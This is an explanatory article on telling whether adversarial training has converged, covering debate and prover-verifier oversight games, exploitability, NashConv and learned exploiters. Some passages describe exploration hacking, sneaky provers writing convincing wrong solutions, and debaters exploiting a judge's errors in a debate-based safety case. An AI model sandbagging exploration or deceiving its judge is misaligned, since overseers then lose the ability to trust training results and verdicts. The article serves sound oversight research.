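# How to tell whether adversarial training has converged: exploitability, cross-play and other diagnostics

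## Training two models against each other, and why it may not settle

Adversarial training trains two machine-learning models against each other. Each model earns its reward at least partly at the other's expense, and both keep changing during training. The best-known example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. AI safety researchers have applied the same idea to oversight, the problem of judging work that a person or a weaker model cannot check unaided. Two common designs are debate, in which models argue in front of a judge, and the prover-verifier game, in which one model tries to convince another that a solution is correct.

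A developer who trains a single model can decide when to stop by watching its loss fall and level off. When two models train against each other, each one's reward depends on its current opponent, so the reward curve can be flat whether training is finished or the strategies are cycling, drifting or stalled.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

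| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A strategy can be a single move or a set of probabilities over moves. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per game, while rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. Every uneven mix has a best response that beats it, but no strategy beats the even mix of a third each, because every strategy averages exactly 0 against it.

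When both players use the even mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoff. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) bases its analysis on this fact. The shared payoff is called the value of the game, and here it is 0. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than this value a best response earns against it.

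A neural network's strategy is its whole policy, meaning everything its weights make it do on every input. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. In self-play, a model trains against its own current version, and rock-paper-scissors shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a learner begins with rock and at each stage switches to the best response to its last checkpoint. It goes to paper, then to scissors, and after three stages it is back at rock, even though every checkpoint beat the previous one in every game.

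Training two models against each other may not settle if the game is intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper does not beat scissors. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transitive game as one where this never happens, so that players fall into a single ranking. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain that self-play produces ever stronger agents if the game is roughly transitive, but that otherwise "stronger" has no meaning until someone specifies against whom. The rules of a debate don't determine whether it is transitive.

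The order in which players commit can also matter. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first to the strategy that will serve it best once the other player, the follower, plays its best response. The order makes no difference in rock-paper-scissors, where a leader who commits to playing each move with equal probability still averages 0. It matters a good deal when the players' interests partly coincide, as in prover-verifier games, where theorists want the equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

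### Two oversight games

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its probability of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow one line of argument to a point that a person can assess, without surveying every destination.

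In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles in a debate on competition-style mathematics problems. As Alice, the model writes a solution, and as Bob, it criticises that solution. A weaker model with frozen weights then votes eight times on whether Alice wins. Alice's reward is the fraction r of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. The rewards sum to 1 instead of 0, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

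Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads the answering model to give correct answers to almost all questions. The criterion needs to cover every equilibrium because a developer cannot choose which one training finds.

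Even a game that meets the criterion guarantees nothing about models that have not reached an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues list stable training as a separate hope. They describe a possible instability, similar to the rock-paper-scissors loop, in which agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest strategy that turns up by chance.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other design, for problems with a yes-or-no answer. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", so the two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. The goal is a verifier with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier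 when the true answer is yes, and soundness means that no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

Whether an equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol depends on who commits first. If the prover commits first, its best policy is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any information against it. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If both choose simultaneously, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs of strategies. Suppose the prover sends messages that carry no information, and the verifier ignores them and guesses from base rates. The prover gains nothing by sending better proofs, because the verifier would ignore them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading empty messages. A test that checked only whether either player could gain by changing alone would therefore pass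 this pair.

The useless arrangement disappears when the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the particular problem, and the prover then responds to that strategy. A verifier that commits to checking proofs does better than one that guesses, because the prover will respond by supplying proofs. Anil and colleagues proved that, under this ordering, a protocol is complete and sound if and only if it is an equilibrium.

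Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics. Their prover is randomly assigned one of two roles. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it. In each training round, the verifier first learns to predict correctness on a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, and the prover then learns by reinforcement learning against that verifier. An honest equilibrium here is one where the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model class can write.

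Kirchner and colleagues proved that this property is equivalent to the verifier-leading equilibrium, assuming the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. They acknowledge that language models do not satisfy this assumption. They have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and their alternating scheme aims at an approximate local one. In theory, then, both games have good equilibria, but whether gradient training reaches them is an open question.

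### Why gradient steps can circle

A simple example of the difficulty is a game in which each player controls one number. One player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change f by moving alone.

The function f = xy arises in simple games such as matching pennies, a two-move relative of rock-paper-scissors. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 if the coins match while the other wins 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, the expected payoff to the player who wants a match is 4xy. Any such game has the form f = xy around its even mix, up to a constant.

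Now let both players follow their gradients with steps of size h. The slope of f in the x direction is y, and its slope in the y direction is x, so the simultaneous updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this calculation to explain the oscillations in GAN training. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, which is about 1.005 when h = 0.1. After 100 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium a little more than one and a half times and are about 1.64 times as far from it as when they began.

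Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. With h = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to cover roughly the same angle, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by only about 5 per cent. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) gives this function as an example where simultaneous steps diverge at any learning rate, unless the players start exactly at the equilibrium. If the players take turns instead, so that y responds to the updated x, the distance stays bounded, as Gidel and colleagues show, but the players keep circling the equilibrium and never reach it.

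It is hard to tell from the score that the players are moving steadily away from the equilibrium. Suppose they start at x = 1, y = 0 and take simultaneous steps with h = 0.1. The value of f rises to about 0.54 by step 8, is back near 0 at step 16 and reaches about −0.63 at step 24. A developer who smooths the curve over a few dozen steps sees a line close to 0, which is the value of f at the equilibrium.

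Training is different when a single learner controls both numbers and minimises x² + y². With the same step size, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.8, so the loss falls at every step and the distance is effectively zero after 100 steps. A falling loss is evidence of progress here because there is only one quantity and every step reduces it. (The progress is on the stated objective, which may still be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted.) In a zero-sum game, one player's improvement is the other's deterioration, so the changes in their losses cancel. The debates of Kenton and colleagues are zero-sum by construction, apart from penalties for length and formatting. Without those penalties, Alice's and Bob's rewards average 0.5 at both the start and end of training, however much both have improved.

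In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) trace both problems to the lack of a single objective. The guarantee that gradient descent reaches a local minimum holds for one objective but fails when several losses interact. In games like xy, the players' combined gradient rotates around the equilibrium instead of pointing towards it. They add that without a single objective there is also no way to measure progress.

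Several more sophisticated optimisers converge on the xy game, but they may not converge on other games. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a two-player game with only one point of zero gradient, where each player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. An algorithm that stops only where the gradient is zero, and that avoids points like this one, must in this game either diverge to infinite losses or keep moving forever. With a single loss, by contrast, plain gradient descent converges under mild conditions. Letcher leaves open whether games of practical interest contain such points. The result therefore doesn't show that debate training fails to settle, but it does rule out a general theorem that training settles in every game, so the evidence has to come from the particular run.

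### The convergence claim in the debate safety case

At least one prominent argument for AI safety depends on that evidence. A safety case sets out, claim by claim and with support for each, why a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one at the UK AI Security Institute for a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company, where the worry is that the agent might sabotage research. The sketch has four key claims:

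1. "The training process has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game."
2. At any such equilibrium, no more than a small, bounded share of the system's answers are wrong.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set bound.
4. At that error rate the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The convergence claim is about an equilibrium between the debaters' policies, not between their moves in a single debate. At a global equilibrium, neither debater can raise its expected payoff by switching to any other policy. A local equilibrium rules out only gains from switching to nearby policies. The bound on mistakes applies only if the system has reached a global equilibrium.

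Buhl and colleagues divide the convergence claim into three parts. One is that efficient models playing such an equilibrium exist, which would need a mathematical proof. Another is that training has reached a local equilibrium, which could be supported by diminishing returns from further training and a check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. This support is the weakest of the three, given how the xy game behaves. Developers look for diminishing returns when training a single model, but when two models train against each other, a reward can stop rising because the opponent is improving just as fast.

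The remaining claim is that the local equilibrium is approximately the global one. To argue that training could find the global equilibrium in reasonable time, the sketch cites the fact that small Stackelberg games, whose strategies fit in a table, are quick to solve. It describes this as weak evidence, because debate between language models is not such a game. The main danger, according to the sketch, is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The sketch describes this view as "mostly a hunch" and gives no evidence for it. Training could also get stuck in a local minimum, and the sketch has no good evidence against that either.

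Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same programme, says that a model whose loss curves look converged may still be exploration hacking, and suggests also testing whether its performance holds up when the weights are perturbed. The safety case needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models are not passing up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain a robust one, but they list some early ideas, such as drawing many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward better exploration could bring.

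One idea on the list is to hold Alice's policy fixed and train Bob further against her, which developers can do with tools they already have. If Alice's reward does not drop significantly, that is evidence that she was not holding back. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the extra training searches for a best response to Alice, since Bob may also fail to lower her reward because he explores no better than before.

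## Convergence, cycling, drift and stalling

A safety case that depends on convergence needs a definition that a particular run can pass or fail. Take a game between players A and B. At training step t they play the policies $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are their expected payoffs. The amount A could still gain is the payoff of its best response to B's current policy, minus the payoff it gets now:

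$$g_A(t) = \max_{a}\, u_A(a, b_t) - u_A(a_t, b_t).$$

B's possible gain, $g_B(t)$, has the same form. Neither gain can be negative, because a player can always keep the policy it has. If both gains are at most some small ε, the two policies form what *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* calls an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a debate where the payoff is the probability of winning, ε = 0.02 means no other policy would raise either debater's win rate by more than two percentage points.

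Training has converged if neither player can gain more than ε (the gain condition) and this remains true as training continues (the persistence condition). Developers can only observe a run for a finite time, so they have to state how much further training the persistence claim covers.

A stalled run fails the gain condition. Its policies may stop changing, as they would at an equilibrium, but at least one player has stopped learning even though a better response exists. This can happen when one model is so much stronger than the other that it wins almost every game whatever it does, which leaves it with almost no gradient.

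Cycling violates the persistence condition. The training keeps returning to policies similar to earlier ones, so even if one checkpoint is close to an equilibrium, the gains from deviating grow again afterwards. In the worst cycles, no checkpoint is close to an equilibrium.

A drifting run fails both conditions. Its policies keep changing without returning to earlier ones, and at every checkpoint some player could gain more than ε by switching policies, though the policy that achieves this gain may differ between checkpoints.

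### The best-response loop

The rock-paper-scissors learner that always switches to the best response to its last checkpoint is the standard example of cycling. *InnateCoder* (2025) calls the procedure iterated best response and points out that it considers only the latest policy. Over one full turn of the loop, the scores are:

| Stage | Policy | Score against itself | Score against the previous checkpoint | Score against the first checkpoint | Gain open to a best response |
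|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Paper | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | Scissors | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Rock | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

An opponent can gain 1 against the learner throughout training, the largest gain possible in this game, so the learner has made no progress. A developer who watched only the self-play score and the score against the previous checkpoint would miss this, because the first is stable and the second shows each checkpoint beating the last.

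In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every agent's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses against others, so that no agent is better than any other on average. Few games are purely cyclic. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game they consider is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so two debaters could keep improving their arguments while their tactics cycle.

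A cycle is also easy to miss if the developer has seen only part of it. After stage 1, the record contains only rock and paper, so paper looks like the stronger policy.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found that learned policies cycled under plain self-play in a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors, but not when the learner trained against all its past policies. When the learner trained without the older half of those policies, earlier policies could exploit the latest one.

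### Three runs with the same flat curve

In an invented debate game, the judge always votes for the longer argument and tosses a coin if the lengths are equal. Each debater can write up to 1,000 words. The only equilibrium is for both to write 1,000, because any shorter argument loses to a longer one. A developer trains three pairs of debaters on this game, and the two members of each pair always write equally long arguments.

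| Run | Words per argument at rounds 1, 5 and 10 | Win rate against each other | Win rate of a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Drifting | 100, 300, 550 | 50% | 100% |
| Stalled | 300, 300, 300 | 50% | 100% |

In the drifting run, both models add 50 words each round and neither gets ahead. They will reach the limit at round 19 and converge there, so drift may be a stage on the way to convergence. Without a word limit, they would go on forever, since the game would have no equilibrium. Biologists call this situation, in which both sides change and neither gains ground, the Red Queen effect. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) traces the name to the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. In the stalled run, neither model ever tries an argument longer than 300 words,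 so there are no wins from longer arguments for training to reinforce.

A self-play score can reveal little about how well an agent plays, because even a perfect player would score 50 per cent against itself. The language agent in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) won nearly 50 per cent of games in self-play but only 56.59 per cent against an opponent that moved at random. Against Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue, its win rate fell from 35.24 to 5.40 per cent as the number of simulations rose.

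Ratings can plateau before training has converged, even when they are measured against a fixed set of opponents. *ShuttleArena* (2026) describes policies that learned simulated badminton by playing recent copies of themselves. Their ratings against a pool of frozen checkpoints levelled off at around 3 million training steps. When the researchers trained policies against a wider range of past opponents, the ratings kept rising until 5 to 6 million steps. The earlier plateau was therefore a stall, since the same kind of learner could reach better policies. Individual runs varied, and the later plateau could be another stall.

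A falling reward does not necessarily mean that a model is getting worse. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a proposer writes search tasks and a solver tries to answer them. The solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9 when the researchers trained only the solver, but dipped when they trained both. They attribute the dip to the proposer writing harder tasks. The jointly trained system had the best average score in their comparison, which supports this explanation.

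### Local, global and restricted equilibria

The gain condition compares a player's current policy with all other policies for a global equilibrium, but only with nearby ones for a local equilibrium.

Suppose Alice's policy is fixed and Bob wins 50 per cent of debates by pointing out small slips in her solutions. If he recomputed every answer instead, he would win 70 per cent. If he split his effort equally between the two, he would do neither well and win 40 per cent. Every small step towards recomputing lowers his win rate, so gradient training leaves him where he is. If Alice can't improve by small steps either, the pair is at a local equilibrium, although Bob could gain 20 percentage points by switching entirely to recomputing.

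Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, point out that local equilibria can be arbitrarily far from global ones. More computing power alone may not help, because the problem comes from taking small steps. They also show that in a finite game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is a global one, because giving a better strategy even a small probability raises a player's payoff. If Bob recomputes in one debate out of a hundred and carries on as before in the rest, his win rate rises from 50 per cent to 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 70 = 50.2 per cent. A single network benefits from this only if a small change to its weights makes it recompute now and then, and if training samples enough of those debates to detect the improvement.

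Balduzzi and colleagues warn in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that gradient methods cannot be expected to find global equilibria. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) adds that finding one is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for every game. A global equilibrium may not even exist if each player has to commit to a single strategy. Take f = sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimise f and the other chooses y to maximise it. Either player can set x + y to any value, so the minimiser can always bring f down to −1 and the maximiser can always bring it up to 1. Their possible gains, f + 1 and 1 − f, add up to 2 at every point, so at least one player can always gain 1 or more, and no training method could make this game converge.

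An equilibrium can also be restricted by what the players can represent or learn. Oliehoek and colleagues define a resource-bounded equilibrium as one in which neither player finds a better response in a single search using all its computing resources. If both searches can come within ε of a true best response, the result is also an ε-Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the failure to find a better response may only show that the searches were weak. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that progress can stall even in transitive games, because of local minima or a policy network that cannot express the required strategy.

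*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) proves that in a certain class of games, large enough networks can reach an approximate equilibrium. The proof combines an equal mixture of several smaller networks into one larger network. This shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

Suppose the models in the game where the longer argument wins cannot write more than 300 words. The run that looked stalled has then converged relative to those models, but both debaters would still lose every debate to a model that could write more. Anyone claiming convergence should therefore state which opponents the claim covers. In a prover-verifier game, for example, an equilibrium among provers of today's size is little evidence of how well the verifier will do against a stronger prover.

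### Converged does not mean honest

The 1,000-word debaters meet both conditions for convergence, since no opponent can gain anything against them and further training doesn't change them. But the judge in this game rewards length, so a false answer padded to 1,000 words does as well as a true one of the same length. Training has taught both players to exploit the judge, which researchers have also seen in real debate runs.

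This is why Buhl and colleagues make convergence and accuracy separate claims in their safety case. The accuracy claim needs a proof that equilibrium play gives nearly the same answers as a process that takes far more computation, because it explores every possible line of argument and asks a simulated human judge about each. It also needs evidence that this process gives true answers. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic errors. For example, a debater might define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only one part would find it valid, even though the whole argument is false.

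Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, could provide evidence about the judge, although a judge who is reliable on those questions may not be reliable on questions that nobody can check. More training cannot replace this evidence. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes when the reward is bad. In the length game, better exploration would lead the stalled debaters to write 1,000 words instead of 300, without making them more honest.

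An equilibrium can be useless even when no player is deceived. Anil and colleagues consider a verifier that knows the problem before it chooses its strategy. It can ignore the prover and always give the right answer to that one problem, so it never learns to check a proof. They compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the players learn the problem, and proper proof-checking is an equilibrium in only three.

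Theory can sometimes connect the two claims. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is complete and sound when the verifier's loss there is zero, meaning it makes no mistakes. The proof does not cover a trained verifier whose loss has stopped falling above zero. Its remaining errors could be the ones a sneaky prover has learned to use.

Honest answers don't imply that training has converged either. A debater may give true answers throughout a run and still be unable to defend them against an attack it has not yet faced.

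### When the words change and the payoffs do not

Two debaters at the 1,000-word equilibrium may phrase their arguments differently at every checkpoint. The judge considers only word count, so rephrasing does not affect who wins. Both gains stay at zero, and the run has converged even though the outputs keep changing.

In their work on symmetric zero-sum games, Balduzzi and colleagues call an agent redundant if it behaves identically to a mixture of other agents in the population. For example, adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors makes the payoff table larger without changing the game. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the players' distance from the set of equilibria can shrink to zero without the players ever settling on one equilibrium.

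Drifting among equilibria is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that A's strategy from one equilibrium and B's from another also form an equilibrium. Interchangeability can fail in a prover-verifier game because the players' interests partly coincide. For example, if the prover changes its notation and the verifier adapts, the pair may do as well as before, but the new prover may not convince an older copy of the verifier.

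A change in one player's strategy can be harmful even if the score against the current opponent stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy scores 0 against an even mix of the three moves. If both players start at the even mix, one can shift to pure rock without changing the score, but the other could then gain 1 by switching to paper. After such a change, the developer has to check that neither player could gain much by switching strategies.

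### When the average settles and the current policy does not

If the best-response loop runs for 100 stages, from stage 0 to stage 99, the learner plays rock 34 times and paper and scissors 33 times each. An opponent facing a randomly chosen checkpoint could gain only 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01 on average, by playing paper. Against the latest checkpoint alone, it could gain 1. The average strategy is therefore almost at equilibrium, even though the latest checkpoint is as exploitable as the first.

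Cycling is common in theory as well as in toy examples. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of learning rules in which each player favours the moves that would have done best so far but is penalised for committing too fully to any of them. They proved that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every move, such as matching pennies, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The players' average strategies over time still converge to equilibrium, as *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) had shown for two-player games.

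Regret, a common measure of learning in games, is the average amount a player has lost compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that regret can shrink just as well in a system that cycles as in one that settles, so it cannot be used to tell the two apart.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) observes that the classical results on self-play mainly concern the average policy. According to *COMAL* (2024), several self-play methods for aligning language models converge on average, but their last iterate, the latest policy, diverges. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the latest policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converged poorly even in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker.

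The order of updates alone can determine whether training converges. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a game in which one learning algorithm, from the same starting point, settles on a single equilibrium if the players update in turn, but if they update simultaneously, the total amount they could gain never shrinks to zero.

Whether such a run has converged depends on what the developer deploys. A developer who picks a past checkpoint at random for each debate is using the average strategy, and can claim convergence for that mixture. This requires storing and running many copies of a large model, which Wang and colleagues regard as prohibitively expensive for language models. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is not a substitute, because the resulting network will not necessarily play the average strategy. A developer who deploys only the final checkpoint must show that it meets the gain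 condition, regardless of how well the average strategy does.

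## Exploitability and learned best responses

To check the gain condition, a developer needs a number for how much each player could still gain. NashConv adds the two gains together, each being the payoff of a best response minus the current payoff:

$$\text{NashConv}(a_t, b_t) = g_A(t) + g_B(t).$$

It is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Neither gain can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both gains are zero.
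2. Both gains are zero exactly when neither player can raise its payoff by changing alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The proof doesn't need the game to be zero-sum, so it also covers prover-verifier games, including their useless equilibria.

Exploitability describes one policy at a time. In a zero-sum game whose value to player A is $v_A$, the exploitability of B's policy is

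$$e(b_t) = \max_{a} u_A(a, b_t) - v_A,$$

and A's is defined in the same way. The two exploitabilities add up to NashConv, because the players' payoffs cancel and so do their values. They need not match the two gains one by one. If A always plays paper and B always plays rock, A has nothing to gain, while B could gain 2 by switching to scissors. Yet both policies have an exploitability of 1, since some opponent beats each of them every time. A developer who wants to know which model is weak should therefore look at exploitability.

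Developers rarely know the value of their game, but Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) show in *Approximate Exploitability* that NashConv can be calculated without it. In a zero-sum game, NashConv is the score of the best response to A plus the score of the best response to B.

Papers define "exploitability" differently, so published figures can differ by a factor of two. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *StratFormer* (2026), on opponent modelling in poker, also reports half of NashConv, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average gain per player. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum, which in a two-player zero-sum game equals the duality gap.

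### Why a learned estimate is a lower bound

Suppose a checkpoint plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per game against it, paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best response is to play paper every time. The value of the game is 0, so the checkpoint's exploitability is 0.3. If both players use this mix, their self-play score is 0 and NashConv is 0.6.

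Now suppose the developer cannot see these probabilities and instead trains an exploiter, a new opponent whose only goal is to beat this one frozen checkpoint. Training ends with an exploiter that plays rock with probability 0.2, paper with 0.6 and scissors with 0.2. It earns

$$0.2 \times (-0.1) + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = 0.12.$$

The exploiter has found the right weakness but attacks it only part of the time, so the developer estimates exploitability at 0.12 when it is actually 0.3. A worse exploiter could score less, or even lose. No exploiter can average more than 0.3, because the best response is by definition the policy with the highest average. A learned estimate is therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

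A high exploiter score is therefore more conclusive than a low one. If an exploiter earns 0.12, the checkpoint fails the gain condition for ε = 0.05, however badly the developer trained the exploiter. If it earns 0.01, the checkpoint may be close to equilibrium, or the exploiter may just be weak.

The bound applies to the average score, and a score measured over a limited number of games can exceed that average by luck. This is more likely when a developer trains ten exploiters and reports the best score, because choosing the highest favors lucky results. Playing many games reduces this bias, and retesting the chosen exploiter in fresh games removes it. If each game's score is between −1 and 1, the standard error over 100,000 games is at most about 0.003.

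### Why the exact figure is out of reach

For a small game, a program can compute the best response exactly by working backwards from the last decisions. In each situation that the exploiter can tell apart from others, called an information set, the program averages over everything the frozen opponent might hold and do, then keeps the action with the highest expected payoff. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) used this method for Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, and for a form of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. Leduc poker has 936 information sets, according to *StratFormer*, and Timbers and colleagues needed only 30 microseconds to compute a best response in it.

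The work of calculating exploitability exactly grows with the number of decision points. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em at roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, which is barely feasible. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, too many for any computer to visit. In debate, a single argument of 300 tokens (word pieces), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could be any of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ texts, and an exact calculation would need the opponent's and the judge's reaction to each.

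Even an exact exploitability figure may not distinguish a strong program from a weak one. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one particularly clever line of play and one that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training the exploiter needs. This measure also suits prover-verifier training, where the exploiter is a new sneaky prover trained against a frozen verifier.

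### Local best response

Before learned exploiters were practical, Lisý and Bowling introduced local best response, an approximate best response for poker in which the exploiter does not learn. At each decision, the exploiter uses the opponent's known policy to work out which cards the opponent probably holds. Without planning any further moves of its own, it then scores each possible move with a simple rule that assumes the opponent will call every bet from then on. Timbers and colleagues report that this procedure exploited a surprising number of past winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

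In some tests, the method won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the size of the pot or all its chips. A true best response never scores lower when it has more options, because it can ignore the extra ones. If an exploiter's score drops when it gains options, that is a sign that its search is falling short. This check is just as useful for learned exploiters.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies the idea to competitive Pokémon battles. At every decision, the exploiter receives the agent's strategy for that turn and picks the best reply under a fixed evaluation. Its win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, and 50 per cent means the exploiter found no weakness. Each test has 256 games, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, too large to detect a small weakness.

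The same work also shows that exploitability depends on how the agent's moves are chosen. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, a best response gained 0.0004 per decision against the agent's full mix of moves, 0.032 when the agent sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours its likelier moves, and 0.117 when it always chose its most probable move. The strategy was thus nearly unexploitable as computed but about 300 times more exploitable as played in evaluation. Similarly, a language model sampled at temperature 0 follows a different policy from the same weights sampled at temperature 1, so a developer should train exploiters against the version that users will get.

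### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on a hand-written poker rule. Once one player's policy is frozen, the other player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies. The exploiter's reward curve is also easier to interpret than a self-play curve, because its opponent is not improving at the same time. Their method combines learning with search:

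1. At its turn, the exploiter samples a possible hidden state, such as the opponent's cards, with the probabilities that the opponent's policy and the moves so far imply.
2. It simulates how the game might continue from there. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the outcome wherever a simulation stops early.
3. After many simulations (800 in the card and dice games), it chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.
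4. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the final results, so that later searches start from better guesses.

The exploiter samples hidden states instead of looking at the real one, because a player who could see the opponent's cards would win more than any legitimate best response.

They tested the method in two games small enough to compute NashConv exactly. Against a player that moved at random, the version with a neural network found 94 per cent of the exact NashConv in Liar's Dice and 86 per cent in Leduc poker. A version that stored its estimates in a table found 97 per cent in Liar's Dice and more than 99 per cent in Leduc, so most of the shortfall came from the network's approximations. Against agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, the neural network version found 97 per cent in Liar's Dice and 93 per cent in Leduc.

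Those trained agents were slightly more exploitable than random play, with a NashConv of 4.78 in Leduc poker compared with 4.74 for random play. A match against a strong opponent would have hidden how weak they were. A near-equilibrium player won only 0.72 per game from the Leduc agent, about 30 per cent of what a best response could have won, because an equilibrium strategy is meant to be hard to beat, not to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

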